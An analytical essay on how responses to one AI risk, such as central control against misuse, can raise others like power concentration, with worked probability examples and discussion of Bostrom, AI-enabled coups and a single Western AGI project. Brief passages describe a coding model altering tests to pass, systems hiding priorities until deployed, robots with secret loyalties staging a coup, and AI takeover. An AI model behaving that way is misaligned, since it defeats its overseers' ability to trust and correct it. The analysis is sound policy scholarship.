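# How responses to one AI risk can raise another

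## Risk sources, responses and side effects

A risk tradeoff occurs when a measure that lowers one risk creates or raises another. The problem is familiar from the side effects of medicines and from rules on pollution, food and road safety, and it also arises in policy on artificial intelligence (AI). A government may place the most capable AI systems under tight central control to keep them from terrorists, and the few officials who run the systems may then have power that nobody can check. A state that has suffered an AI-assisted attack may rush its own systems into service, leaving little time to test them. Either measure may achieve its aim and still leave people in more danger than before, because AI poses more than one risk.

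### Four sources of AI risk

A risk source is the origin of a possible AI catastrophe. By 2019 analysts commonly recognised two: people misusing AI and systems failing by accident. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a third, structure, meaning the competition and the distribution of power around the technology. It included misalignment, where a system competently pursues the wrong goal, under "accidents", which covered every harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists misalignment separately, alongside misuse and "systemic" risk, and treats accidents as a factor that makes all the others worse. Keeping accidents as a source and separating misalignment from them gives four sources: misuse, accidents, structure and misalignment.

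Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. One example is the deepfake (a realistic synthetic video) of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, surrendering.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. For example, a programming system that is rewarded each time its code passes a set of tests may learn to alter the tests instead of writing working code. Grey and Segerie also describe a worse variant, in which a system behaves well throughout training and shows different priorities once it can act on them.

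In an accident nobody means harm and the system has no wrong goal. A self-driving car misreads the road ahead and hits somebody.

Structural risks are harder to picture because they can arise without any system failing or any user being malicious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state feels secure as long as it could strike back after an attack, which requires missiles and submarines that an enemy cannot find and destroy. AI that could find them by sifting sensor data would take away that security. In a crisis, even a state with purely defensive aims might then feel pressed to escalate first. AI would have made the resulting war more likely, even though the war itself might involve no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer this as an illustration and leave open how plausible it is. As a rough test based on their idea, a source of risk is structural if changing one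 person's or one machine's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same.

The sources mix in practice, and an accident that seems to come from one may turn out to come largely from another. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Uber's engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit, and a better vision system would not have addressed either concern.

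Racing and power concentration are the two structural dangers that matter most among the side effects of a response. Racing means developers or states cut precautions to reach a capability before a rival. Power concentration means AI gives a small group control that others can no longer check or reverse.

### Two kinds of misuse

The word "misuse" covers two threats that call for different remedies. One is that people who are weak now could gain the means to do enormous damage. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried seriously to make biological weapons and failed, and the fear is that a similar group could get the missing expertise from an AI system. The damage might grow little or not at all, however, if the same systems helped hospitals, laboratories and software engineers block attacks as much as they helped the attackers.

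The other threat comes from people who are already powerful. A head of government might use AI to watch and police a whole population and stay in office permanently, or the head of an AI company might use the company's systems to seize power.

To keep weak actors from misusing a model, developers can train it to refuse dangerous requests or remove dangerous knowledge from its training data. They can also control access. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time) can keep a model on its own computers and cut off a user who asks for help with a weapon. Developers give up that control when they release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

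Refusals and computer security do much less to stop misuse by people who already hold power. The head of a company, or a government that takes the company over, has lawful authority over the model and may be able to order a version without refusals. Better security helps prevent theft but doesn't restrict the owner. Checks on the owner are better suited to this threat, such as public disclosure of what a company is building and internal rules that stop one person from acting alone. Refusals may still help, because an executive who needs an unrestricted version has to obtain one, and a company can set up procedures so that colleagues notice. But a government that only wants to track dissidents may not need an unrestricted version.

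Reducing one of these threats can also increase the other. To keep AI from weak actors, a government or company will usually reserve it for a trusted few, who could then misuse it to concentrate power. Power could also become concentrated without misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the possibility that AI brings increasing returns to scale, so that large companies grow at the expense of small ones. Ordinary competition would then leave a few companies in control, and the source of the risk would be structural.

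### Target risks and countervailing risks

The vocabulary for side effects of this sort comes from health and environmental regulation. Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, a collection of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, distinguished the target risk, which a measure is there to reduce, from the countervailing risk, which the same measure creates or increases. They then sorted the results by type of harm and by the people who bear it. Esty, in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, his 1996 review of the book, sets out the four combinations:

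| | Same people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same type of risk** | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| **Different type of risk** | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

Sovacool (2024), in *The low‐carbon risk society*, gives an example of each. Regulators ban a fungicide because it may cause cancer, and the fungi that survive put other carcinogens into the same food: an offset. The ban also pushes up the price of organic food, so shoppers turn to cheap, salty food and raise their risk of heart disease, which is a substitution. A factory stops releasing toxic fumes by turning them into hazardous waste for a landfill, and thereby transfers the chemical danger from its own neighbours to the landfill's. If the factory closes instead, the neighbours breathe cleaner air and the workers lose their jobs, a transformation. (Where Sovacool's paper defines the four terms, it swaps "substitution"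 and "transfer"; his examples follow the book's usage.)

Car airbags show why the second question, about who bears the risk, deserves as much attention as the first. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* ("iatrogenic" is the medical word for harm caused by treatment), cites 1997 figures from the American road safety regulator. Since their introduction in the 1980s, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. The driver-side bag was an offset, with one death for about every 79 lives saved, and drivers as a group gained. The passenger-side bag was closer to a transfer, with one child killed for about every five people saved. Both airbags saved more lives than they took, but few parents would have thought that settled the matter.

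Regulators could have weakened airbags, which would have saved some children but led to the deaths of some adults. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener, 2020) describes a better solution, which was to put children in the safer rear seat and develop airbags that adjust to the occupant.

Because a global AI catastrophe would affect everyone, the grid's column for "other people" is often nearly empty. If central control prevents a terrorist pandemic and leads to a worldwide tyranny, all of humanity bears both risks, so the tradeoff is a substitution. But when a state races to deploy a poorly tested system to protect its own citizens, it also exposes everyone else to the system's failures, including people who had no say in the decision.

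A single response can also have several side effects. Sovacool collected 75 published examples and classified each as a single type, which gave 19 offsets, 25 substitutions, 14 transfers and 17 transformations. He picked them for variety, so the counts don't show how common each type is. When he looked closely at household solar panels, he found all four types. Some owners use more electricity because they feel they have done their part for the climate (offset), and some risk electrocution when they clean the panels (substitution). Discarded panels become electronic waste (transfer), and installers die in accidents at work (transformation).

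*The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, by Rascoff and Revesz, sorts tradeoffs in another way, by how directly the measure leads to the harm. In a direct tradeoff, such as an airbag injuring a child, the causal link is usually robust. In an indirect one, the harm depends on a chain of later events, so the link is weaker. One indirect category, the "lulling effect", belongs with what other writers call risk compensation, in which people take more risk because a safety measure makes them safer or makes them feel safer. Most countervailing risks of AI policy are indirect, because they depend on what a rival government, a company or a user does next. This makes them easy to assert but hard to measure.

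Side effects can also be good. Rascoff and Revesz cite stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which were meant to clean the air but also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. They complain that tradeoff analysts habitually leave out such coincident benefits, which are reductions in risks that a measure did not target.

Wiener's 1998 article distinguishes a side effect from what is lost by spending money or attention on one problem instead of another. Patients in a hospital with unlimited medicine would still have bad reactions to it, and immunisation can save money overall while causing some illness. Likewise, a cheap AI policy may have serious countervailing risks and an expensive one may have none. A side effect also differs from a rise in risk share, the percentage of the total risk that comes from one source. If a treaty halved the risk from misuse and changed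 nothing else, misalignment would make up a larger share of the remaining risk without becoming more likely. A rising share therefore doesn't show, on its own, that a measure has done harm.

### Why responses follow one visible event

Governments often do not look for these tradeoffs routinely. Graham and Wiener's explanations, as Esty reports them, have more to do with institutions and habits of mind than with bad intentions. An agency is responsible for its own field, so it can easily ignore harms to another agency's field or to people with no voice in the decision. Officials and voters also respond to whatever is recent and visible. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill aroused great passion, while burning coal aroused much less despite its well-documented damage to the air. Esty calls the result the "risk of the month". Legislators also write narrow laws and oversee them through separate committees,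 which can oblige an agency to disregard side effects it knows about.

Hospitals provide some evidence that organisation matters more than carelessness. Wiener cites a large study of medical records in New York State, which attributed 72.3% of treatment-caused injuries to something other than physician error. He concludes that the main cause is fragmentation, because the different parts of a hospital do not share what they know. Applying this to regulators is an analogy, but a ministry that works on AI-assisted terrorism and a competition authority that worries about monopoly could easily fail to share what they know in the same way.

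Analysts of AI describe a related habit of looking only at the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that talk of misuse and accident focuses attention on the person who abused the system or the machine that failed. This leads to usage guidelines, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment of the guilty, which leave in place the pressures that made the event likely. Researchers writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University draw the same lesson from Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. After a levee broke, the response was a flood control system costing $14.5 billion. Hollowed-out public services and other crumbling infrastructure also contributed to the deaths, and flood control does not fix those problems.

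Regulators usually correct a bad rule after they see its effects. Wiener's 2020 essay notes that they can't learn this way from a disaster that could end civilisation, because it is too rare and too final. He takes this as the strongest case for precautions, but adds that the precautions need checking too, since a measure against one catastrophe might bring on another.

An obvious cure is a single body that weighs all the risks together, and here the tradeoff analysts disagreed among themselves. Graham and Wiener rejected the idea of an all-powerful "physician king" and wanted officials at every level to think more broadly, with only modest central oversight. Esty thought this too abstract to be of much use and preferred a small expert group with authority across agencies, which Justice Stephen Breyer had proposed. Their quarrel was over pesticides and drinking water, but a similar one runs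 through AI policy, where central authority is itself among the responses with a countervailing risk. The main routes from response to new risk are these:

| Response | Target risk | Countervailing risk |
|---|---|---|
| Central control of the most capable systems | Misuse by weak actors | Power concentration |
| Limits on access to models | Misuse by weak actors | Dominance of a few large companies |
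| A race to answer a rival's attack | Further attacks by the rival | Misalignment and accident, through weaker safety work |
| Slower development | Misalignment and accident | A lead for less careful or hostile developers |
| Safer systems | Accident | Risk compensation by users and developers |
| More obedient systems | Misalignment | Misuse by whoever gives the orders |

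## Telling a smaller total from a changed mix

Every response in the table above lowers one risk and may raise another, so its worth depends on the size of both changes. Baum (2019) studied a similar tradeoff in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*. Nuclear explosives could deflect an approaching asteroid, but a programme to use them might make nuclear war more likely. His test, given in a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), is whether the plan lowers one risk by more than it raises the other. Applying that test to AI requires a way to combine several risks into one total.

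### The total and the break-even point

Suppose that several catastrophes are possible over some period, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Suppose also that they are independent, so that one happening makes the others neither more nor less likely. The chance of escaping the first is 1 − p₁. The chance of escaping all of them is the product of the separate chances of escape, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

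total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

In an example with invented numbers, misuse has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe, misalignment 5% and power concentration 4%. (The example leaves out accidents for brevity.) The chance of avoiding all three is 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.96, or 85.7%, so the total risk is 14.3%. Adding the three risks gives 15%, which is slightly too high because addition counts a future with two catastrophes twice.

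A government now puts the most capable AI systems under central control. This halves the risk from misuse, to 3%, and raises the risk from power concentration to 6%. The total falls to 13.4%, but without the side effect it would have fallen to 11.5%, so the side effect cancels about two-thirds of the gain. If the risk from power concentration had risen to about 7%, it would have cancelled all of the gain. This break-even point would be the same whether the misalignment risk were 1% or 20%, because the same factor multiplies the chance of escape before and after.

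As a rule of thumb for small risks, a response lowers the total if it cuts the target risk by more percentage points than it adds to all the other risks together. In this example, central control removes 3 points and adds 2. If it also led to worse safety work and raised misalignment by 1 point, the gain would be gone. A measure that raises another risk can therefore still be worthwhile. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) likewise argues that techniques for aligning AI systems with their developers' intentions might be worth using even if they inevitably made misuse more likely, depending on how much they changed each risk.

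The subtraction shortcut fails when the risks are large. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) compare two dangers that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the first chance to 9% does more good than raising the second to 80%, since 9% of 40% is more than 4% of 80%. In a tradeoff with the same figures, a measure that raised the first chance from 4% to 9% but cut the second from 80% to 40% would gain 5 percentage points and lose 40, yet overall survival would rise from 3.2% to 3.6%. When every risk is below about 10%, subtraction is close enough for most purposes.

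People are bad at this kind of calculation. In two experiments, Elga and colleagues asked 2,072 people in the United States to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent dangers to minimize the chance that any of them struck. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive. Doing part of the arithmetic for them did not help. Elga and colleagues suggest labelling each complete plan with its effect on overall risk, instead of having decision-makers compare projects one by one. The participants were not officials and none of the projects had side effects, but the suggestion also suits responses that lower one risk and raise another. "Halves the risk of misuse" and "cuts the total from 14.3% to 13.4%" describe the same response, but the first sounds much better.

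### Share and level

A risk's share of the total can rise while its level stays the same. In the example, if central control halved misuse without any side effect, the sum of the three risks would fall from 15 points to 12, and power concentration, still at 4%, would rise from 27% of the sum to 33%. A newspaper could truthfully report that power concentration now made up a third of the risk, up from about a quarter, and readers might wrongly conclude that the policy had made it more likely.

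Epidemiologists warn students about this mistake when they teach "proportionate mortality", a cause's share of all deaths. The textbook *Gordis Epidemiology* compares two imaginary communities in which heart disease accounts for 10% and 20% of deaths. It kills 3 in every 1,000 people in both, but the second community's overall death rate is half as high. In another of the book's examples, deaths from heart disease double while deaths from cancer stay the same, and cancer's share drops from 25% to about 17%. Heart disease can also account for 30% of deaths in two communities even though it kills people at twice the rate in one of them.

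A risk's share of the total can therefore fall even as the risk itself grows. If a bungled response doubled the risk of misuse to 12% and raised the risk of power concentration to 5%, power concentration's share would fall from 27% to 23%.

Shares are useful for deciding where to spend next. The philosopher Toby Ord proposes in *The Precipice* (2020) that when risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should divide its resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to the total. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that the book puts hardly any effort into estimating tractability. Either way, the principle only guides future spending. Working out what a past measure did requires knowing each risk's level with and without it.

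### Risks that depend on one another

Independence is the least believable assumption in the formula. If the three catastrophes in the example could never happen together, the total would be the sum of the three risks, which the response lowers from 15% to 14%. If instead the less likely catastrophes only ever happened alongside the most likely one, the total would equal the largest single risk. That is 6% both before the response (misuse) and after it (power concentration), so the response would not lower the total.

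Risk categories can overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks and acknowledged that an AI system helping somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under two of them. Even assuming some mitigation, the experts gave each risk more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The formula would combine these estimates into a total of more than 70%, counting some disasters more than once.

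One risk can also trigger another. Suppose that half of the 4% risk from power concentration comes from emergency powers that governments would take after an AI-assisted attack, including attacks too small to count as catastrophes. A response that halves the number of attacks removes 1 point of that risk, while central control adds 2, for a net rise of 1 point. The response therefore looks better than in the original sum.

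A measure's effect on other risks depends on how it averts the first. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* considers how much longer a lifelong heavy smoker who died of lung cancer at 54 would have lived without the cancer. If he had never smoked, he might have gained many years, because he would also have been less likely to die of heart disease or diabetes. If chemotherapy had saved him, those other dangers would have remained and he might have gained few. Among responses to AI risk, catching would-be attackers one at a time is like chemotherapy because it leaves the other risks in place. Easing the pressure to race is more like not smoking, because hurried testing contributes to both accidents and misalignment. As *Long-term survival of cancer patients compared to heart failure and stroke* points out, analysts often assume that causes of death are independent, even though tobacco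 contributes to several of the diseases they study.

### When the risks fall

Someone who survives one danger still faces the others, and demographers account for this in their life tables. *The impact of the major causes of death on life expectancy*, a study of China, estimates how much longer people would live if a given disease vanished but the other causes of death remained.

The effect can make a response seem to have a side effect when it has none. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year brings a 2% chance of a misuse catastrophe and a 1% chance of permanent tyranny, and that whichever happens first prevents the other. Over 50 years, the total risk is 78% and the chance of tyranny is 26%. If a response halves the yearly risk from misuse, the total falls to 64% but the chance of tyranny rises to 32%. Tyranny's share of the total also rises, yet its yearly risk is still 1%.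 Its chance over the whole period rises because misuse catastrophes are less likely, which leaves more years on average in which tyranny could arise. Comparing yearly risks avoids mistaking this for a side effect.

The effect nearly disappears when the risks are smaller. In the first example, it adds only about a tenth of a point to the risk of power concentration, even if misuse always happens first. The effect can also be hard to detect in real populations. *Long-term survival of cancer patients* cites a study of Spanish women that found falling death rates from heart disease and stroke had no significant effect on cancer deaths.

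A measure can also reduce risk early and add to it later. Suppose central control cuts misuse risk by 3 points in its first decade, after which attackers find other suppliers and the reductions stop. The agency that runs the system remains, and adds 1 point of power-concentration risk every decade. The policy has then cut total risk by 2 points after ten years, has made no net difference after thirty, and has raised total risk by 1 point after forty. Saeri and colleagues asked about the five years to late 2030, and a forecast over that period would show only the early benefit.

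Timing matters even when the overall probability stays the same. Unintentional injury was the fourth leading cause of death in the United States in 2020, but it was the leading cause of years of life lost before age 75 because it kills so many young people. A measure that only postponed a catastrophe by thirty years would likewise be worth something, since people would live those thirty years and might find a better defence in that time.

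### Outcomes that differ in kind

The discussion so far has treated all catastrophes as equally severe. Total existential risk, the combined chance of disasters that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, depends on the same assumption. The encyclopedia entry "Total existential risk" calls the assumption typically warranted for disasters on that scale. It is much harder to defend when comparing a million deaths with permanent authoritarian rule.

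Saeri and colleagues ran into this problem. Their top severity level covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and "authoritarian lock-in". They concede in a footnote that these may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

The choice of weights can change whether the response looks worthwhile. In the original example the response takes 3 points off misuse and adds 2 to power concentration, so it helps only if a tyranny is less than one and a half times as bad as a misuse catastrophe. If the tyranny is a hundred times as bad, the harm outweighs the benefit by more than sixty to one. If the misuse catastrophe is a pandemic that kills everybody, the response may look good again. People who expect every regime to fall eventually will give tyranny a low weight, while people who think AI could make one permanent will count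 all the generations who would live under it. More data about AI will settle only part of this disagreement, since part of it is about values. An analyst can leave the weight open and report the ratio at which the answer changes, which here is one and a half.

Weights also affect whether "at least one catastrophe" is the right measure. Elga and colleagues use it because, after an extinction, it hardly matters which other disasters would have followed. But after an attack that kills a million people, it matters a great deal whether a tyranny follows, so adding up the weighted risks makes more sense for disasters that people can recover from.

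### How sensitive the answer is

The sum needs an estimate of how much the measure cuts its target risk and how much it raises each of the others, over a stated period. It also needs a view on how the risks are linked and how bad each outcome would be. When the risks are small it does not need precise levels, which is fortunate, but small errors in the changes are enough to reverse the result. The table repeats the first example, in which the total before the response was 14.3%, for different outcomes:

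| Power concentration after the response | Total if misuse falls to 3% | Total if misuse falls to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (no side effect) | 11.5% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 13.4% |
| 6% | 13.4% | 14.3% |
| 7% | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| 8% | 15.2% | 16.1% |

If central control cuts misuse by a third instead of a half, a rise in power concentration to 6% is enough to cancel the whole benefit. Nobody can estimate these risks to within a point. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, even the panel's average answer on the danger from racing had a 95% confidence interval nearly ten points wide. The panelists did judge each risk both with and without mitigation, which is the right comparison, and some of the uncertainty should cancel when the same people judge both cases. But they judged a package of "pragmatic mitigations", so their answers cannot show the effect of any one measure.

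Sometimes it is unclear whether a response raises or lowers the total risk. Asteroid strikes are perhaps the best quantified global catastrophic risk, yet Baum could not reach a firm conclusion about using nuclear weapons to deflect asteroids, mainly because the weapons' effect on war is uncertain. They may make major wars rarer by deterring them, or they may only make wars worse when they happen. Baum judged, with little confidence, that a nuclear deflection programme would tend to raise the overall risk.

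## Central control against misuse, and the concentration of power

The worked example assumed that central control of AI would halve the risk of misuse and add 2 points to the risk of power concentration. In the argument for expecting this increase, an attack, or officials' fear of one, leads the government to license developers, monitor computing power and users, or gather the leading developers into one state-backed project. Fewer people then control the most capable systems, and fewer outsiders have the knowledge or means to restrain them. A president, security chief or project director can then abuse power, or seize more of it, with less resistance.

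Any step in this sequence might not happen. A legislature might answer an attack with one narrow rule, courts might keep a licensing office honest, and the people in command might behave well for decades. If each of the three steps after the attack had an even chance of following from the one before, all three would happen one time in eight. Power could also become concentrated without the controls, so the countervailing risk is only the risk they add.

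Each kind of control gives the state a different power. A licensing office decides who may build an advanced system, so it can also refuse a company whose owner criticises the government. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips, so a government that makes data centres report their customers can learn who is building those models. Monitoring users is the most intrusive control, because people talk to AI systems about their work, health and politics. A filter that detects bomb recipes can be changed to detect protest plans too. Once these controls exist, a government can misuse them just by changing its instructions, without having to build them first.

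### Bostrom's case for strong policing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case that civilisation may need powers of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He thinks we were lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

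His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act for gain, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

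Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds each only partly effective. Scientists can rediscover what a censor suppresses, restricting materials is useless if they are already widely available, and threats of punishment do not deter someone who is willing to die. He is left with two general remedies. One, aimed at weak actors, is policing that stops individuals almost without fail. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate.

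The policing would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If all of them tried and the police stopped 99.9%, about eight would still succeed. To have a 90% chance of stopping everyone, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000.

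Policing that effective would need something like Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software would classify the wearer's activity and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person a year, the system could watch the whole world for less than 1% of global output. AI therefore affects both sides of his argument, because it may help a small group build a weapon and it also makes watching everybody cheap.

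Critics have disputed the premises. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological progress is not guaranteed. The number of would-be attackers greatly affects how reliable the police must be. If there were eight instead of 8,000, the police could miss one attempt in 76 and still have a 90% chance of stopping everyone. That would still require very good police, but perhaps not a camera worn by every person. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

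### Bostrom's own warnings

Bostrom's two remedies have serious drawbacks, which he lists only briefly because he thinks people already know them well. Better tools of social control could protect a despot from rebellion. An intolerant majority could use universal surveillance to impose its views on everybody else. A world government captured by a bad ideology might last indefinitely, since it could forbid the experiments that would reveal a better system. Strong domestic control might not make states safer from one another, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that could tax, conscript and spread propaganda effectively.

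A worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it. The state would then acquire its new powers before any attack had taken place.

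He suggests two ways to limit the danger. The first is a design he calls "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each official sees only the information the task requires. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to this, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. The second is to keep the aim narrow. His argument supports the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as preparing a mass killing, but not the power to police opinions.

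However, Bostrom also argues that even if a well-intentioned surveillance project carried a real risk of totalitarianism, it could lower that risk overall by forestalling a worse project that a government would otherwise start in a panic. He expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. So the right comparison for controls adopted in calm times may be the controls that would follow an attack, rather than no controls. But this holds only if the careful system prevents the harsh one. A frightened government could just as easily remove the careful system's safeguards and extend it.

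Bostrom would begin with partial measures in the most dangerous fields. For biology he proposes background checks in some laboratories, requiring suppliers to verify their customers, and closer tracking of key materials. He would also have a few closely monitored firms synthesise DNA as a service, so that fewer people own the machines. AI developers do something similar when they keep a capable model on their own computers and vet the people who use it. Such measures burden the public much less than a freedom tag. Bostrom warns that they protect only against certain threats, and perhaps only for a time.

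### How AI could replace a ruler's helpers

Rulers can use surveillance to identify their opponents, but until now they have still needed people to act on the information. Bostrom mentions in a note that the leaders of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev held all three of the Soviet Union's "nuclear briefcases". The coup collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

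*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this need for willing helpers. It identifies three ways this could happen.

One way to concentrate power is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. A general who orders conscripts to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. Robots would refuse only if somebody had built them to, and the person giving the order might have decided beforehand whether they would.

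A developer could also give AI systems a secret loyalty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe military robots that pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. Such a loyalty might be hard to remove, because AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors and could pass it on to them.

The third way depends on a few executives or officials having exclusive access, for a period, to AI that far surpasses humans at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking. They could use it to gain power step by step until nobody was able to stop them. This might end in an ordinary military coup, or in a takeover by a group that had built its own armed force or by an elected leader who had dismantled the checks on the office.

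None of these methods strictly requires central control. The head of one company among several could attempt any of them, especially if that company had pulled far ahead of the others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend more government oversight of the leading AI projects as a protection against coups, along with sharing the best systems among several parties and buying critical systems from more than one supplier. Oversight can therefore prevent a seizure of power or make one easier, depending on whether it adds or removes people who can say no.

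A coup could also raise the risk of misalignment. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that people attempting a coup would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use humans to keep those systems under control. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. If that is right, central control could make both a coup and an AI takeover more likely, and the two might happen together.

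The evidence for these claims is reasoning and historical analogy. Nobody has yet staged a coup with AI soldiers, and the argument depends on AI systems being able to do most of the work that armies and civil services do now. The evidence is strongest for the claim that rulers depend on helpers, which has a long historical record.

### One Western project or several

The most drastic form of central control would put all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do) into a single project. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, considers this idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this is.

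A single project should reduce racing at home because it would have no domestic competitors. Forethought expects the gain to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project might still race one another, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition also benefits safety, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A merger would end these "races to the top" along with the harmful races.

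Centralization also has mixed effects on security. A thief who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run it without restrictions. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so it might attract more serious attacks, and sooner. It could also give attackers more ways in if it employed more people in more buildings than the separate companies would have. The government might also secure several companies without merging them, by supplying or requiring protection.

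Forethought distinguishes between weak and strong thieves. A merged project would be harder to steal from but a more tempting target, so it would stop weak thieves more reliably than strong ones, and China is among the strongest. Merging the projects should therefore do more to keep weapons-related capabilities from terrorists and minor states than to keep the technology from China. This counts in the project's favour, because the purpose of central control here is to prevent misuse by weak actors.

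Pooling all the West's computing power could either ease or intensify the race with China. It might ease the race because a country with a long lead can slow down when its systems become dangerous. But the lead might not grow, because China might pool its own computing power, or because a large official project might be bureaucratic and short of new ideas. The project could also provoke China to obstruct American development, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. And if politicians had justified the project by the need to beat China, they would find it hard to explain a pause.

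The strongest argument against a single project is that it would concentrate power. Nobody outside it would have comparable systems, and few would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing or find a secret loyalty. The project would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind. It would also be closer to the government than any one of several companies could be, if only because the president has limited time to deal with AI companies. Secret loyalties and exclusive access are most dangerous under these conditions.

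Careful design could reduce the problem by letting other companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and by legally barring the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought doubts that such limits would last. Competing companies share their technology because withholding it would lose them money, but a single project would share it only while the policy stayed in force, and might one day be powerful enough to ignore the policy.

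Whether a single project is worth creating depends heavily on how likely misalignment is. Forethought puts that risk below 10%, lower than many analysts do. Suppose that a single project cut misalignment risk by a tenth, by reducing racing, and raised the risk of power concentration from 4% to 7%. Someone who thinks misalignment has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would see a gain of 1 percentage point and a loss of 3, and would oppose the project. Someone who agrees about these effects but thinks the chance is 50% would see a gain of 5 points and the same loss, and would favour it.

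Some readers of Forethought's note made this kind of objection. One applied Bostrom's urn to AGI itself, treating each extra project as another draw and so another chance of producing a misaligned system. Another argued that a merger would greatly slow progress, which anyone who fears misalignment would welcome. Forethought accepts that its best guess could be wrong. Regulation might fail to restrain competing companies, the government might be unable to secure more than one of them, or China might lack the chips to speed up.

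Others say the debate is pointless because a single project is coming anyway. They argue that training costs keep rising, that one developer may pull permanently ahead once AI does the research, and that governments will want control for national security reasons. Forethought replies that higher costs lead to fewer projects but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the income and both still cover their costs. Governments could limit a leader's advantage by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best one. They could also get much of the control they want through contracts.

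Forethought concludes that the number of projects matters less than how well governments design them. A single project could do only the basic training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies. Or several projects could continue, but a central body would have to approve any attempt to train a much more capable system. The second design is a form of licensing, so it raises the earlier worry about the official who can refuse a licence.

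Several governments could instead share control. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), also from Forethought, examines whether this would be desirable and what the best feasible form would be. Partner governments could check one another, which a purely American project would not allow. But if every major power joined, nobody outside the project would be left to compete with it, and it would become the single point of failure that Bostrom feared in a world government.

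### What the United States did in autumn 2026

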